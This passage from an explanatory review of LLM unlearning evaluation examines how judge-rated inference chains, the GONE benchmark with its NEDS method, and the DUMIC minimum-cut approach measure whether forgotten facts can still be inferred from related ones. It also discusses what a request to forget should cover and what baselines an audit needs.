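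Some of the clues are close to paraphrases, and a thorough set of reworded questions might have caught them. For example, one model's answer that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C. became uncertain, with the entropy rising from 0.44 to 1.33, but the model still gave the answer that he "worked at" the club. Other clues require inference. After unlearning, a model no longer firmly linked B+H Architects to Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, but it still linked the firm to a property company and identified that company as the building's owner. The judge counted this as support for the original link, although a company can own a building that another firm of architects designed.

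### How far to trust the judge

To check o4-mini's ratings, the researchers had three PhD students rate the subgraphs for 50 targets, after removing random facts from the subgraphs to vary the strength of the evidence. The study reports a strong correlation between the students' ratings and o4-mini's but gives no coefficient. Some disagreements came from human error. In one case, raters gave 0 to a subgraph of 47 triples that contained the target itself.

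In another disagreement, the target fact was that Mooresville is in Iredell County, North Carolina. The model placed Mooresville in Mecklenburg County, Mecklenburg County in the town of Pineville, and Pineville in Iredell County. The subgraph's human rating was 4, but o4-mini gave it a 1 because it found no valid route. The chain reaches the right answer by putting a county inside a town. A model that outputs "Yes" too readily will produce many such chains, and the instruction to treat every triple as true prevents the judge from rejecting them.

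The search also relies on having the answer in advance, because it keeps only chains that end at the right object. Someone who didn't know Mooresville's county would have to compare the chains leading to every candidate county. A useful control would be to run the same search for false targets, such as Mooresville and a different county, but the study doesn't report one. If false targets also got high ratings, the ratings for true targets would be weak evidence of what someone could learn from the model.

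Unlearning looked more effective when the researchers lowered the entropy limit to count only facts the model was more confident about. They conclude that weakly held facts can reveal the target fact. Some of the extra support at the higher limit may also come from false triples that the model accepted.

### GONE: questions across a fact's neighbourhood

*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't need a judge. It covers facts from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense relations. Each target has direct, paraphrased and reverse questions, plus multi-hop questions that require the model to combine two or three facts. The unlearning methods train only on the direct questions.

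The forgetting score is one minus ROUGE-L recall, the word-overlap measure that TOFU used, so a higher score means more forgetting. Locality is ROUGE-L recall on facts about the same subject that should give no clue to the target. If a model has to forget Einstein's Nobel Prize, for example, it should still know other facts about him. To choose these facts, the researchers exclude related types of relation and require more than three steps in the graph between each fact's answer and the target's.

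Dahal and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, NEDS, which applies NPO to the target and trains the model to keep ten closely related facts. These are the results for the Wikidata questions.

| Model | Version | Direct forgetting | Multi-hop forgetting | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | NPO | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
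| Mistral 7B | Original | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | NPO | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | NEDS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The original Mistral model had a multi-hop "forgetting" score of 0.58 before unlearning, which is more than half of its final score. This is surprising because the benchmark is supposed to include only questions that the original models answered correctly. Llama's locality rose from 0.73 to 0.94 after NPO, which can't have added new facts about these subjects to the model. The score probably depends partly on how the model phrases its answers.

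A third measure, the knowledge connectivity score, averages ROUGE-L recall over the paraphrased, reverse and multi-hop questions. It fell by 0.18 after NPO and by 0.52 after NEDS. The researchers interpret a larger fall as deeper removal, but general damage to the model would also lower the score.

Many of the multi-hop questions start from a target fact instead of leading to it. One type asks for the country of a film's director. A model that has forgotten who directed the film may fail this question because it lacks the first step. That failure shows that the loss affects questions that depend on the forgotten fact. It doesn't show whether someone could work out the director's name from other facts the model kept, as in the example of Ana Reis.

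The perfect scores for NEDS also need explaining. Many of the answers are countries, capitals or languages, so even a model that had never learned the facts should sometimes guess right. In another experiment on Llama, the average probability of the forgotten answers fell only from 94% to 79%. In a test of whether NEDS still works with badly chosen related facts, its direct forgetting score under normal conditions was only 0.062, about the same as the original model's. The paper does not reconcile these figures with the score of 1.00.

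On RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, NEDS reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts from 90.7% to 57.7%, while the other methods kept it between 82% and 87%. Dahal and colleagues attribute this drop to neighbours that are closely entangled with the target.

### Cutting the supporting paths

If a target fact can be inferred from related facts, a developer can try to remove some of those as well. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called DUMIC, which they test on the Harry Potter novels using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. One possible target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from their having the same parents.

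DUMIC starts by asking the model for facts about Ron, then about the people and things the model mentions, until it finds chains of facts that link Ron to Ginny. It also uses a tool that translates the model's internal states into words, to find entities the model didn't mention. Another LLM discards chains that don't support the target. DUMIC then looks for a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total model confidence whose removal breaks all the remaining chains.

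Suppose the model has these invented confidences.

| Chain | Link to Ron | Link to Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur is the father of both | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Molly is the mother of both | 0.8 | 0.7 |

DUMIC has to break one link in each chain. The links with the lowest total confidence are the two to Ginny, at 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. Removing them would make the model lose the facts about Ginny's parents but keep those about Ron's. Choosing links by confidence protects the facts that a model holds strongly, but a fact it holds weakly may still matter to somebody.

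The researchers score each chain by its lowest-confidence fact. If a chain's lowest confidence falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the chain scores 0.5. If the model gets any fact in the chain wrong or answers "Unknown", the chain scores 1. They average these scores over the chains for each target and then over 100 targets. The average doesn't include the target question itself. This measure has the same name as the one in the YAGO study (Unlearning Effectiveness Score), but it uses different evidence, so the numbers are not comparable.

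These results are for NPO combined with training on a retain set. "Nearby" is the share of answers about other facts in the neighbourhood that stayed the same.

| Facts to forget | Number (Qwen / Gemma) | Qwen: chains | Qwen: nearby | Gemma: chains | Gemma: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 / 100 | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 / 232 | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |
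| Targets and all supporting facts | 616 / 639 | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |

Removing every supporting fact was the most effective way to break the chains, but it also did the most damage. With plain NPO or gradient ascent, it gave Gemma a perfect score of 1.00, but every nearby answer changed and the model's score on a reasoning test fell to zero. A model that can't answer anything would also get a perfect score, because it has no intact chains. Removing only the minimum cut avoided this collapse.

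Part of DUMIC's advantage comes from training on more examples. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only set to 236 examples, its score with plain NPO rose from 0.79 to 0.89, closing about three-quarters of the gap to DUMIC's 0.93. Across five unlearning methods, DUMIC still scored 0.03 to 0.17 higher than the enlarged sets, but it also changed more of the nearby answers, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

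The average can also hide chains that survive. If DUMIC breaks nine of ten chains and leaves the last untouched, the target scores 0.9, but someone can still infer it from the remaining chain. The search found at least one valid chain for 96% of Qwen's targets and 93% of Gemma's, but it may have missed others. For Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of the full reference graph found 2,794. The method also became less effective with more targets. Qwen's average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

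Finally, a chain that appears broken may still be in the model but hidden. The score relies on multiple-choice questions, and the study did not retrain the models on other facts to see whether the missing links came back.

### How much does a request to forget cover?

Wu and colleagues argue that a model hasn't properly forgotten a fact if an adversary can deduce it from other facts extracted from the model. The argument is strongest when the aim is to prevent people from learning the fact. Someone who wants a private address removed gains little if users can still get the street name and a description of the house from the model. Similarly, removing a dangerous procedure does little good if a reader can still put it together from its steps.

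One argument against removing the supporting facts is that they are true, often harmless and useful to other people. Ana Reis asked the developer to remove her citizenship, not the location of Porto. Dahal and colleagues come closest to this position, since NEDS trains the model to keep facts closely related to the target. But they also count it as a failure if the model can still infer the target in several steps, and a developer can't always satisfy both demands. For example, a developer can't keep all four links between Ron and Ginny and their parents and also prevent the model from inferring that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

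Under the reference-model standard, the location of Porto should stay, because a model trained without any text about Reis would still have learned it. Whether her birthplace should also stay depends on whether the forget set contains only statements of her citizenship or everything written about her. The person making the request has to choose what the forget set contains, because neither the standard nor any measurement can determine it.

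What people can find elsewhere also matters. Removing Porto's location from the model would protect nobody, because anyone can look it up. Removing Reis's birthplace might protect her if few other sources give it. A developer could account for this in the minimum cut by giving public facts, such as geography, a very high weight, so that the cut removes private facts about the person instead. If the only clues are public, blocking the inference would damage the model with almost no benefit.

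### What the baseline has to include

If an audit counts a fact as known when the model can infer it from other facts, the tester has to ask the original model about each supporting fact as well as the target questions. As with single questions, the tester must judge unlearning only by the chains of facts that the original model knew in full.

Nearby facts that don't support the target also need a baseline, because losing them is collateral damage. The tester has to decide which facts belong in which group before seeing the results. Otherwise, if the model forgets who Ginny's parents are, one tester could call it deep forgetting and another could call it collateral damage.

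A knowledge graph makes this work manageable but limits what an audit can find. YAGO3-10 has only 37 types of relation, and the search for clues covers only entities near each other in the graph. Wei, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may know entities and links that the graph lacks. Missing links can also spoil the choice of facts to keep, since two related facts may look unrelated if the graph lacks the connection between them.

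Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by building their graph of 1,862 entities and 4,122 triples from the full text of all seven novels and filling in relations that the text only implies. No such complete text exists for a real person. Some clues also aren't chains of facts. A model that has lost every fact about Ron's and Ginny's parents could still guess that the two are related, because the surname Weasley appears twice in the question.
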